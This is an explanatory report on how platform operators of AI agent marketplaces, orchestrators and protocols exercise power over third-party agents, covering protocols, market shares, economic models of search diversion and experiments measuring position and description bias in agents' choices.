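# Platform Operators as Governors of AI Agent Ecosystems: Power, Accountability, Neutrality and Audit

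## Agent marketplaces, orchestrators and protocols, and who runs them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as searching, messaging or buying, on someone's behalf. Agents find one another, and the tools and shops they need, through marketplaces, directories, orchestrators (assistants that hand out work) and protocols (shared formats and rules for messages). Whoever runs such a service is a platform operator. A few large technology firms run the best-known services, but the agents that use them often belong to others, such as shops, banks, travel companies and plumbers. Competition authorities, courts and computer scientists have begun to ask what power operators have over those agents, whether that power amounts to governing, and who can hold operators accountable.

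### The basic terms

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, the model becomes an agent when it has a memory that outlasts a single exchange, can plan the steps toward a goal, and can use other programs as tools. The agent then works in a loop. It takes in the current situation, reasons about it, picks an action, carries it out through a tool, stores the result and starts again.

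The French competition authority draws the boundary in much the same place. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on competition in the agent sector, treats an assistant as an agent once it does more than converse and begins to set goals, plan, coordinate other agents and act on outside systems. For convenience, the authority uses "agent" for both assistants and agents, which matters when counting them.

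Qi and colleagues give a technical reason for using several agents instead of one large one. The more skills a developer packs into a single agent, the more its instructions and objectives conflict and the more its tasks compete for the limited text it can process at once. A simpler reason is commercial. A plumber's appointment diary is on the plumber's own system, so someone else's agent has to request access.

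A third-party agent is an agent on a platform that belongs to neither the operator nor a firm the operator controls. The technology it uses doesn't matter, so a plumber's agent on Google's platform is a third-party agent even if it runs on Google's model. A registry is a directory that records agents or tools so that others can find and identify them. An agent marketplace is a registry where customers can also hire or buy the agents or tools listed.

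An agent card is a short, machine-readable file that an agent publishes to describe what it can do and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference documentation requires a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and a list of interfaces, which are the addresses and formats through which the agent takes calls.

The orchestrator receives a task, divides it, picks other agents or tools for the parts and passes information between them. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, compare its position to the browser's on the web and give ChatGPT as an example. The orchestrator is a role more than a product, though, because an agent that receives work from one orchestrator can become one itself by delegating parts of that work.

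### One request from start to finish

Suppose a tenant with a leaking kitchen tap asks an assistant to book a plumber before Friday, for no more than €150. The assistant is the orchestrator. It splits the request into tasks: find out when the tenant is at home, find plumbers, compare them, book one, and pay. The tenant didn't choose these tasks. The assistant's developer shaped them through the model and its standing instructions, and so strongly influenced whether the assistant first asks a question, such as whether the tenant or the landlord pays, or starts right away.

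Next the assistant needs candidates. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), an agent's card sits at a fixed address on its owner's website, so a caller has to know the website to find the card. A tenant looking for a plumber doesn't know it, so the assistant searches a registry or works from a list that somebody configured in advance. Whoever keeps the registry or list decides which plumbers can be considered for this request, and whoever wrote the search decides which of them it returns and in what order. The results are the consideration set, meaning the options an agent sees or retrieves before it chooses.

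The orchestrator then reads the cards. The plumbers, or the software firms that sold them their agents, wrote these, so plumbers do have some influence at this step. Ghumare tells developers that a routing agent reads the skills on the card when choosing where to send work, so the examples under each skill are closer to advertising copy than to documentation. A model compares the wording of the request with the wording of the cards, and small mismatches can send work to the wrong agent. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an office worker whose badge has stopped working. The office management agent should handle this, but its card mentions desks, monitors and meeting rooms, not badges. Because "doesn't work" sounds like a computer fault, the orchestrator is liable to pick tech support. A plumber whose card offers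 "sanitary installations" could plausibly lose the leaking tap job in the same way. The operator's choice of model and instructions determines how much difference in wording the matching tolerates.

The assistant also filters agents by technical compatibility. Each card lists its interfaces in order of preference, and the assistant uses the first one it supports. If it supports none of them, the exchange ends. The people who wrote the protocol and the engineers who built the assistant made these choices long before the tap leaked.

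If two plumbers remain, the assistant sends each of them a message, which opens a task. A plumber's agent can accept the task, reject it, or pause it until it gets more information, such as a photo of the tap. The assistant may ask the tenant for that information or supply it from what it has stored. Either way, the assistant's developer has helped decide how much of the tenant's information is shared, such as the name, address and hours at home. It may also include the €150 ceiling, which a plumber would want to know before quoting. In a trip booking that Kochar and colleagues trace through the same process, the traveler's name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system, while the user typically knows only the first point of contact.

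When the offers come in, the assistant can show both, show one, or book one itself. A default setting often determines which it does. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026 and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier approves actions in the user's place. The classifier is a program that sorts actions into those to allow and those to stop. At the payment stage, a card network or payment firm decides whether to honor an order placed by software.

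Some of this is not yet common practice. In July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence found no company in France whose agent could complete a whole purchase. Agents sent the user to the merchant's website to confirm and pay, although in the United States American Express had begun to introduce tools for complete purchases. By October Kochar and colleagues could cite Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as systems that search for flight connections and book a flight without supervision.

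### What the protocols carry

Four protocols cover most of the steps above. One connects agents to tools, one connects agents to each other, and two rival ones connect agents to merchants. (Who controls them is a separate matter from what they carry.)

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. It has three components: the host, which is the AI application; the server, which gives the agent access to a program or database; and the client, which maintains the connection between them. A server offers tools (functions that do or fetch something), resources (files and data) and prompts (written instructions for a task). The French government's open-data site, for instance, runs a server with one tool that searches for datasets and another that returns a dataset's description. A service needs only one server to work with every compatible assistant,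 instead of a separate connector for each. More than 10,000 servers were active by the end of 2025, according to Anthropic figures cited by the Autorité de la concurrence.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing work from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. Ghumare describes the four objects it standardizes: the card; the task, which has an identifier, a state and a history; the message, which contains text, files, links or structured data; and the artifact, which is the task's output. The protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The tenant's assistant can read the plumber's card, a task number and states such as "working", "input required" or "completed", but not the plumber's tools, model or plan. This is the main difference from MCP, where the caller can identify the exact function it is calling. In practice,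 one agent often uses both, accepting work through A2A and calling its own tools through MCP.

The remaining two protocols handle purchases. Google developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with firms including Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe, and launched it in January 2026. A merchant places a file at a fixed address on its own site, listing what it offers and details such as the means of payment it accepts. Agents read the file and then call each service through an ordinary programming interface or through MCP. UCP also draws on A2A and on AP2, a Google payment protocol. OpenAI and the payment firm Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. Merchants apply to join a program, send in their product catalog as a regular data feed, and build the interfaces that take an order through to payment. Unlike UCP, ACP therefore requires someone to decide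 on merchants' applications, even though both publishers have released their specifications as open source.

Kochar and colleagues found that 16 of 22 large technology and AI companies use MCP in their own products, while only 5 use A2A. Counting support through partner platforms and outside software packages raises the numbers to 18 and 12, though the evidence for three of the 12 is minimal. For now, the tenant's assistant is therefore more likely to encounter the plumber as a tool on an MCP server than as an agent. In both cases, the question remains of who lists the plumber and who chooses which plumber to use.

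### Who runs the platforms in late 2026

Consumer assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Amazon runs Alexa+ and a shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which absorbed its earlier assistant Rufus. Perplexity, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral AI also run assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence describes the main assistants as turning into platforms, because users increasingly reach outside information and services without leaving the assistant.

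Several of these assistants are built into products people already have. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* lists Gemini in Google Search, Gmail, Docs, Android and Chrome, and Copilot in Windows, Microsoft 365, Edge and GitHub. The French authority sees this distribution advantage as the harder barrier for newcomers. A small firm can build an agent on another company's model fairly easily, but getting it in front of users is harder.

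Inside companies, the vendor of the office software often runs the agent platform too. In 2025, Trombino and colleagues named Microsoft Copilot and Google Agentspace as suites that give employees one place to reach many agents. They added that in most cases employees still had to choose or configure the agent by hand, so the vendor controls the list of agents but does not yet choose among them for the employee.

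Cloud marketplaces serve developers. Amazon Web Services (through its Bedrock service), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out models from several companies on demand, an arrangement called "model as a service". Some also host agents. Kochar and colleagues report that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek work inside A2A agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft Foundry, although none of the four companies uses A2A in its own products. OpenRouter, a smaller intermediary, forwards requests to model providers and can inspect the prompts and tool data that pass through it.

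### What the 84 percent measures

According to the same French opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world's agent sector in May 2026. The authority took this figure, the most quoted about the sector, from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app and website use. EMARKETER reports the underlying shares as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, a total of 84.4 percent.

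These are shares of users, measured by Sensor Tower's "True Audience", which the press release for its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes as unique users across mobile app and web. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) puts monthly users at more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each figure by that assistant's share gives a total near 2.4 billion. That total probably adds together the users of each assistant, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would be counted twice. Many people use more than one, as the French authority observes.

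The figure measures public attention more than the use of agents in the narrow sense. Somebody who asks Gemini for a recipe once a month counts as much as somebody who delegates every purchase to it. The figure doesn't cover tasks delegated, money spent or how many third-party agents each firm's platform reaches. The ranking also depends on the measure. By time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, the top three were ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, with nearly 90 percent between them, and Claude was not among them. Both measures show high concentration. Agents still account for little of the traffic to shopping sites. The French authority reports that they sent merchants' websites less than 5 percent of their traffic in France, though the share could approach 25 percent by 2030.

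### Three roles that one firm may combine

A company can make models, own agents, or operate a platform. Google does all three. It trains the Gemini models, owns the Gemini assistant, and runs a cloud marketplace where other developers obtain models. Amazon also does all three, with its Nova models, Alexa agents and Bedrock platform, as does Microsoft, with its MAI models, Copilot and the Azure platform. The plumber only owns an agent, and probably rents the model it runs on.

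Renting a model creates its own dependence. The Autorité de la concurrence distinguishes three ways for an agent's developer to get a model: train one, call somebody else's over a programming interface, or download one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. Calling a model over an interface is the least technically demanding, but it ties the developer most closely to the supplier. If the model's supplier and the platform's operator are different firms, the plumber depends on both.

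They may also be the same firm, and that firm may own a competing agent. Anthropic sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also supplies models to Perplexity. All four companies have assistants that compete with Claude.

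## What an operator can decide for other parties' agents

A company that lists its agent on somebody else's platform, or runs it on somebody else's model, leaves some decisions about that agent to others. Whether this gives them power over the company depends on the definition of power. The usual starting point is Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which says that one party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise do. By this definition, a police officer who directs traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who orders them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept to the right anyway.

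Dahl makes this measurable. Call the powerful party's action w and the other party's response x. The amount of power, M, is the difference that w makes to the probability of x:

M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if the teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power, M, is the difference, 0.98. An operator's power can be measured the same way. If tenants book a certain plumber in 40 percent of requests when the operator lists him first, and in 10 percent when it lists him last, the operator's power over that booking is 0.3. If the plumber then pays for a better position, the operator has power over him too.

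Dahl's measure of power requires a connection between the parties but not intent. An orchestrator that passes over plumbers because its model misreads their cards gives its operator power over them, even if nobody at the company intended it. Dahl also confines power to people and their organizations, so "power over an agent" is shorthand for power over whoever owns or uses it. He found no valid way to combine the number of people affected, the kinds of response and the change in probability into one score. Nobody can therefore say in general whether an operator that slightly shifts millions of bookings has more power than one that can ruin a single firm.

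In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also works by keeping an option from coming up. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) compares several definitions, including one that treats power as essentially the ability to restrict outcomes. Dahl's formula can cover this kind of agenda-setting if w is leaving a plumber off the list and x is the tenant's booking somebody else. But M becomes harder to observe because, unlike the driver who can see the police officer, a tenant who sees two plumbers can't tell that there was a third.

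Market power, the ability to keep prices above the level competition would allow, is different from the power to decide things for other parties' agents. Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, charges developers nothing to list apps in its marketplace, according to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), but it reviews every app before listing it. Conversely, the only plumber in a village may charge a great deal without deciding anything for other plumbers. Market power does make an operator's decisions harder to escape, because the agents the operator turns away have fewer places to go.

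A model maker has a different kind of power, because training shapes how a model behaves wherever it runs, including on competitors' platforms. An operator can change what reaches an agent, or whether anyone receives the agent's answer, without changing the model.

### Admission, cut-off and identity

An operator's most direct power is deciding which agents to admit. According to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025), Slack made its Marketplace the only permitted channel for commercial apps on May 29, 2025. The terms applied immediately to new apps and from June 30 to existing ones. They also limited how outside apps could store, use and share Slack data. These limits mattered to AI companies because a workplace assistant needs access to what employees have told each other. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025) says that the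 workplace search company Glean and others could no longer index, copy or store Slack data long term.

A Marketplace listing did not solve the problem for everybody. Dust, which builds AI agents for companies, told customers it was seeking a listing but that the Marketplace's terms prohibited bulk indexing and company-wide search. Slack said it made the changes because unvetted apps might extract sensitive conversations or undermine the limits on who can read a private channel. It offered selected partners, at first, a search interface that lets an app query Slack without keeping a copy. The security concern is plausible, since a copy outside Slack doesn't reflect later changes in who may read what. But the same rules also limit which products outsiders can build, and Slack's owner, Salesforce, sells AI services of its own.

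An operator or supplier can also cut off a firm it has already admitted. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all of its direct Claude 3.x capacity from Windsurf, a coding assistant. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay. (Cognition bought Windsurf the following month.) Windsurf removed the models from its free tier, looked for capacity from other providers, and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Windsurf would not otherwise have done these things, so the episode meets Dahl's test. Anthropic's power was limited, since users with their own Anthropic account keys could still run Claude inside Windsurf.

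The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports the explanation given by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He said the main reason was the reported sale of Windsurf to OpenAI, since it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned scarce computing capacity. The sale fell through, and by July 16 Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic acted as a supplier of models, not as the operator of a marketplace. It did not use its power over Claude's behavior, since the models worked as before for everyone else.

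An operator must classify a visitor as the customer, the customer's agent or an intruder before applying its rules, and this gives it a less obvious form of control. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that work inside a user's existing account and do only what the user could do by hand. It calls the platform's ability to classify such use as impermissible a residual control right, meaning the authority to decide what the parties could not settle in advance. Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against Perplexity, over a shopping agent that worked in customers' accounts, concerns this power to classify.

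In Zhang and Xu's model, a platform's power to refuse agents discourages investment in them, even if it never uses that power. Users and agent developers have to spend money adapting an agent to a particular platform, and they expect that once they have, the platform could threaten to exclude the agent and demand a share of the gains. An unconditional right to send an agent also has a drawback, because the agent's developer doesn't bear all the harm that a careless agent does to the platform or to third parties.

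Classification also has practical limits. An operator can refuse an agent that calls its programming interface, but some agents click and scroll on the screen as a person would. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, point out that these agents are much harder for platforms to detect and block.

### Ranking, routing and defaults

An operator that admits every agent still has to list them in some order. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, and experiments have found that position can sway agents too. In the best-known case, which predates AI agents, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring its own comparison-shopping service in search results. De Cornière and Taylor (2019) use this example to introduce their analysis in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*.

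Routing leaves the user even less choice, because the orchestrator hands the task to one recipient instead of presenting a list. A search engine does something similar when it answers a query about a place with a map. In a case the High Court in London decided in 2016, the map provider Streetmap argued that Google should pick the map's provider at random instead of always showing its own. The court rejected the idea, partly out of concern that it would keep Google from favoring very good products. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes how an orchestrator can change which outside tools it uses first without building a competing tool or breaking a contract. An open protocol doesn't prevent this, because it lets the plumber's agent connect to any assistant but doesn't require an assistant to use it.

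A default is a choice that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Defaults influence agents' owners as well as users, since many people who configure an agent leave most settings alone. Companies' payments for default status show its commercial value. De Cornière and Taylor cite press reports, the earlier from December 2011, that Google paid about $300 million to be the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox and $1 billion for similar rights on Apple's products. Users of both could switch search engines at any time.

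### Messages, fees, data and rules

An operator that passes messages between agents can shorten, delay or drop them. In May 2025, for example, Slack limited how fast outside software could read messages. A newly installed commercial app outside the Marketplace can request messages from a channel once a minute and receives at most 15 each time. An app that a customer builds for its own use can make at least 50 requests a minute, for up to 1,000 messages each. At these rates, reading 100,000 messages takes the first app more than four and a half days and the second about two minutes. The commercial app can still connect and read, but it is too slow to be much use as an assistant that has to search a company's history.

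Fees affect suppliers directly and give the operator a financial interest in which supplier the user chooses. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase. Hydari and Muzaffar report that by May 2026 OpenAI was recommending that most developers send buyers to an outside checkout instead. Operators can also charge for access. Lin and colleagues say that steep interface fees at Google, X and Reddit discourage independent AI developers.

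Without making a decision against anyone, an orchestrator's operator can observe which tools its agent calls, where tasks fail, which results users accept, and which functions they request repeatedly. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that this information helps the operator improve its routing and, over time, build a substitute for a popular outside tool. As of May 2026, the business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google excluded customers' inputs and outputs from model training by default. But they don't stop the operator from learning which products sell, and outsiders can hardly check whether an operator is only monitoring a service or also learning from it.

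The power to change the rules affects all the other levers, because developers build for the rules in force. In December 2024 Slack made explicit that developers could not train language models on data their apps collected. The Marketplace requirement followed in May 2025, and in October Slack revised the terms again to clarify that apps are not responsible for their users' violations. An operator may also revise a change it has already announced. An earlier version of Slack's rate-limit notice extended the limits to existing installations from September 2, 2025. Slack then postponed this to March 3, 2026, and the current version exempts those installations. The exemption favored developers, but they had to plan for the limits until Slack announced it.

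### When an operator gains by diverting a customer

An operator may have the power to act against its own users but no reason to, because users who get bad recommendations may leave. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, Hagiu and Jullien (2007) asked when an intermediary gains from search diversion, which means sending people to something other than what they want most. Shopping malls do this by placing the most popular stores far apart, so that visitors walk past the others.

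Their model has one intermediary and two stores. Each customer prefers one store, but only the intermediary knows in advance which one. Every store visit takes the customer some effort and earns the intermediary a payment. The intermediary sends a share q of customers to their preferred store first and the rest to the other store first. These diverted customers then go on to their preferred store, so they make one more visit than they wanted.

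Diversion brings more visits per customer but fewer customers. Suppose the preferred store is worth u to a customer, the other store is worth v, and the service sends the customer to the preferred store first with probability q. A customer uses the service only if the cost of a visit is no more than the average value per visit, (u + (1 − q)v) / (2 − q). Take u = 0.8 and v = 0.2. With perfect directions (q = 1), everybody whose cost per visit is below 0.8 takes part. With random directions (q = 1/2), the limit falls to 0.6. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the customers leave. With this even spread, the intermediary still gains from diversion whenever the less preferred stores pay it more per visit, on average, than the preferred ones.

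An agent platform can divert more simply, by booking the second-best supplier and ending the search. Suppose supplier A leaves the user a surplus of 30 (what the job is worth to the user, minus the price) and pays the operator 5, while supplier B leaves the user 28 and pays the operator 15. Booking B instead of A leaves the user 2 worse off and earns the operator 10 more. If the operator refunded the user 3, both would be better off than with A, so diversion isn't necessarily wasteful. But if the user doesn't know about A, the operator has little reason to offer a refund.

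The risk of losing the booking restrains the operator. If a diverted user leaves with probability p, the operator earns an average of 15(1 − p) by choosing B and a certain 5 by choosing A, so diversion is more profitable when p is below two thirds. Even if half of all diverted users left, the operator would average 7.5. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two payments. If B paid 10 instead of 15, diversion would be more profitable only when p was below one half.

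### What restrains diversion

For p to reach two thirds, most diverted users would have to notice a loss of 2 out of 30 and care enough to leave. The user's agent can compare the offers if it sees both, but if it never sees A, it compares B with having no plumber, and a surplus of 28 is a good reason to accept. Leaving A out of the consideration set therefore both diverts the user and lowers p. Voice shopping gives a rough idea of how people respond to a single suggestion. De Cornière and Taylor cite a 2018 Forbes report that 85 percent of Amazon's customers choose the Amazon product it recommends when they shop by voice. Many may have liked the product, so the figure doesn't measure diversion, but it suggests that few look for an alternative.

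A user's agent that doesn't depend on the operator can raise p because it can easily query several registries, and finding A in one exposes its omission from another. This protection is weaker when the operator supplies both the assistant and the registry, because the company that gains from B then controls the assistant that should find A.

An operator has less reason to divert a request when it expects more business from the same user. Suppose it expects nine more requests, each worth 5 if it behaves honestly. Choosing A now brings 5 + 45 = 50 in total. Choosing B brings 15 + 45 = 60 if the user stays, and nothing if the user leaves for good. Diversion now has the higher expected value only if 60(1 − p) exceeds 50, so the threshold for p falls from two thirds to one sixth. A user who notices one diversion in five would therefore deter the operator.

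But repetition doesn't help if users almost never notice. At p = 0.05, diversion still brings 57 on average. A company that orders thousands of repairs can place test orders elsewhere and compare the averages, but a tenant who needs a plumber every few years can't. Long use can lower p, since an assistant that has learned someone's address, habits and budget is harder to replace. Supplier A may notice first because its bookings stop, but it may not learn why.

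Hagiu and Jullien also consider customers who can't observe q but understand the intermediary's incentives. In that case, the intermediary can't keep giving directions that are better than a coin toss. Once customers expect a certain accuracy, the intermediary gains by secretly diverting a few more of them, and the customers know this. Fewer therefore use the service, which hurts the intermediary too. It would do better to commit publicly to a level of accuracy, but only if people can check that it keeps the commitment.

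How an operator earns its income also affects how much it diverts users. In a later model of platforms that carry advertising, Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that platforms which charge users for access have weaker incentives to divert them, because a worse service lowers what users will pay. By that reasoning, an assistant funded by subscriptions should divert users less than a free one funded by suppliers, although a company can collect both kinds of payment. In the model, competing platforms diverted users at least as much as a monopoly did, though they diverted less when users saw them as close substitutes.

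The analysis so far has held suppliers' offers fixed. De Cornière and Taylor let suppliers change their offers in response to an intermediary that owns one of them and steers uninformed customers toward it. If suppliers compete mainly on price, the favored supplier charges more because those customers would come anyway, and they are left with less surplus. De Cornière and Taylor call this conflict. If suppliers compete mainly on quality and earn money from advertising, as many websites do, a larger audience can make it worthwhile for the favored supplier to improve its product. In this case, which they call congruence, steering sometimes leaves customers better off.

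Plumbers probably fall under conflict, since after a competent repair the tenant cares mainly about the bill. If B can count on the operator's recommendation, it can raise its price, and the user's surplus may fall below 28. B also has a reason to raise its price to cover the gap of 10 between the payments.

De Cornière and Taylor then compare remedies. When users are unaware of the bias, the intermediary biases its advice as much as it can. If it must disclose the bias, the result again depends on how suppliers compete. Under conflict, the bias shrinks because users would reject advice that always pointed to the more expensive supplier, but it doesn't disappear, since slightly biased advice is still better than none. Under congruence, disclosure may change nothing because the favored product is better. A duty to give objective advice, which many financial advisers have, helps users under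 conflict, but under congruence it can hurt them by weakening the favored supplier's reason to invest.

The models assume that the user needs something and only has to choose who supplies it. But an assistant can also recommend a purchase that the user would do better to skip, such as a plumber's visit when a leaking tap only needs a new washer. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) identifies conditions under which a monopolist's personalized recommendations reduce welfare when buyers learn the value of its product only by using it.

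## How much ranking, order and routing change what agents choose

An operator that controls a list has power over a booking only if the agent reading the list responds to the order of the options. Researchers have measured this response since 2025 by building artificial shops and marketplaces, changing one feature at a time and counting what agents pick. Agents respond, sometimes strongly, but the effect varies with the model and with how much else the agent knows about the options.

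### The first offer to arrive

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect. The team, most of it at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which every invented customer and business had its own agent. The market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers were looking for either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. Their agents could search, ask questions and pay, while the businesses' agents could answer and make offers.

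Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

U = V × F − P

V is the value of the order to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price. If an order costs $11 on average, V is $22. The right order at $10 then gives a utility of 12. An order at $9 from a restaurant without the live music the customer wanted gives −9, because missing one requirement makes the purchase worthless. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities. The researchers ran each condition five times.

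To test the effect of order, Bansal and colleagues gave agents three identical businesses and changed which came first in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, picked the third business in 57.1 percent of restaurant searches and 66.7 percent of contractor searches. The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and the third almost never, which the researchers summarize as a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

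That ratio is unstable because its denominator is close to zero, so a few more acceptances of third offers would change it a lot. The weakest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, falls well below the headline range. It accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time, a factor of 4.5. But even here, Dahl's measure, the difference in probability, is 0.47. In some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time, which gives the maximum difference of 1.

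When an agent takes the first of several equally good offers, its customer loses nothing, but the businesses that answered later lose the sale. Those businesses would gain more from a faster server than from better food. An operator that carries the messages could also favor one business by slightly delaying the others' offers, unless it has to release all offers in one batch.

Customers lose when the offers differ in quality. In the larger restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues compared agents that received 3 search results with agents that received 100. The longer list reduced welfare by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model can do. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them,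 but contacting more businesses did not reliably lead to better purchases.

The researchers hypothesize that a longer list brings in early offers from unsuitable businesses, which the agents then accept. The size of the losses also depends on the scoring. If every customer began with a suitable order at the average price, moving a third of them to unsuitable businesses at the same price would reduce total welfare by two thirds.

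When the simulation instead gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. A good shortlist can therefore make up for much of an agent's weakness at searching.

### Rows, badges and prices

Shopping pages add other cues, such as prices, ratings, review counts and badges. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They used Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, and created 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied these cues. Because the changes were random, a product's own quality can't explain their effect.

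The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability that an agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products. U_j adds terms for the product's row, column, badges, rating and number of reviews, the logarithm of its price, and the product itself. The top row adds 1.224 to U_j for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 strongly favors the first column, Claude favors the middle two, and Gemini leans toward the third and fourth. A product that Claude picks 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner is picked about five times as often in the middle of the top row. In Dahl's terms, whoever arranges the page has a power of about 0.18 over that choice.

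The effect of the top row can also be expressed as the price increase it offsets. For Claude, the coefficient on the logarithm of price is −1.623, so being in the top row offsets multiplying the price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and only 1.17 for Gemini.

An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection, from 10 percent to 24.3 percent with Claude, 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent. Because agents favor prominent positions but are less likely to choose products labeled as sponsored, an operator that sells those positions has some reason to leave the label off.

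Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a ranked list of product data without pictures instead of a web page, and telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. A model maker can therefore shift sales from one shop's products to another's without anyone changing the list.

The experiment's main weakness is that the agents were shopping for someone who had, in effect, specified no particular requirements, which left plenty of room for position and badges to affect their choices. Telling the agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the platform's endorsement, although some position bias remained.

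Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found much lower values for most of their models. They showed an agent two matched products and raised the price of one until the agent chose it only half the time. When the products differed only in position, the agent nearly always chose the first. With price-sensitive models, a price increase of at most 3.2 percent canceled that advantage. It took 14 percent with GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent with Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which barely react to price. If these figures applied to a €150 plumbing job, first place would be worth at most €4.80 with the price-sensitive models, €21 with GPT-4o mini and over €120 with the last two.

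Part of the gap between 3 percent and a doubling of the price probably comes from the task. A price difference is hard to overlook when two products are otherwise the same. In the mock shop, products also differed in brand, ratings and reviews, so price was one of several considerations. Choosing a plumber is more like the mock shop, because two plumbers rarely offer exactly the same thing. The studies also used different models, which may explain some of the gap.

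### Names and descriptions

When tools do the same job, an agent has to go by their listings or their place in the list. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured both influences. They took ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for programming interfaces, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its tools could handle. They ran every request five times and rotated the list, so that each tool came first once. An unbiased agent would give each tool a fifth of the work. The measure of bias is the distance from such an even split:

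δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|

Bias toward particular tools can be measured as δ = ½ Σ|P_i − 1/K|, where K is the number of tools and P_i is the share of choices that tool i receives. If one of five tools gets 60 percent of choices and the others get 10 percent each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40 percent of the choices would have to move for all five to be chosen equally often. The same formula measures bias toward positions in the list. Across seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, average tool bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and position bias ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Position usually mattered most in groups of tools where the model had no favorite.

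A close match between the request and the tool's description best predicted which tool an agent chose, but the seven features examined explained less than 40 percent of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools changed about a third of Gemini's choices. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

Through training, model makers can also influence what agents choose. Further training Qwen3-8B on text full of references to one tool raised that tool's share from 0.6 to 12.8 percent.

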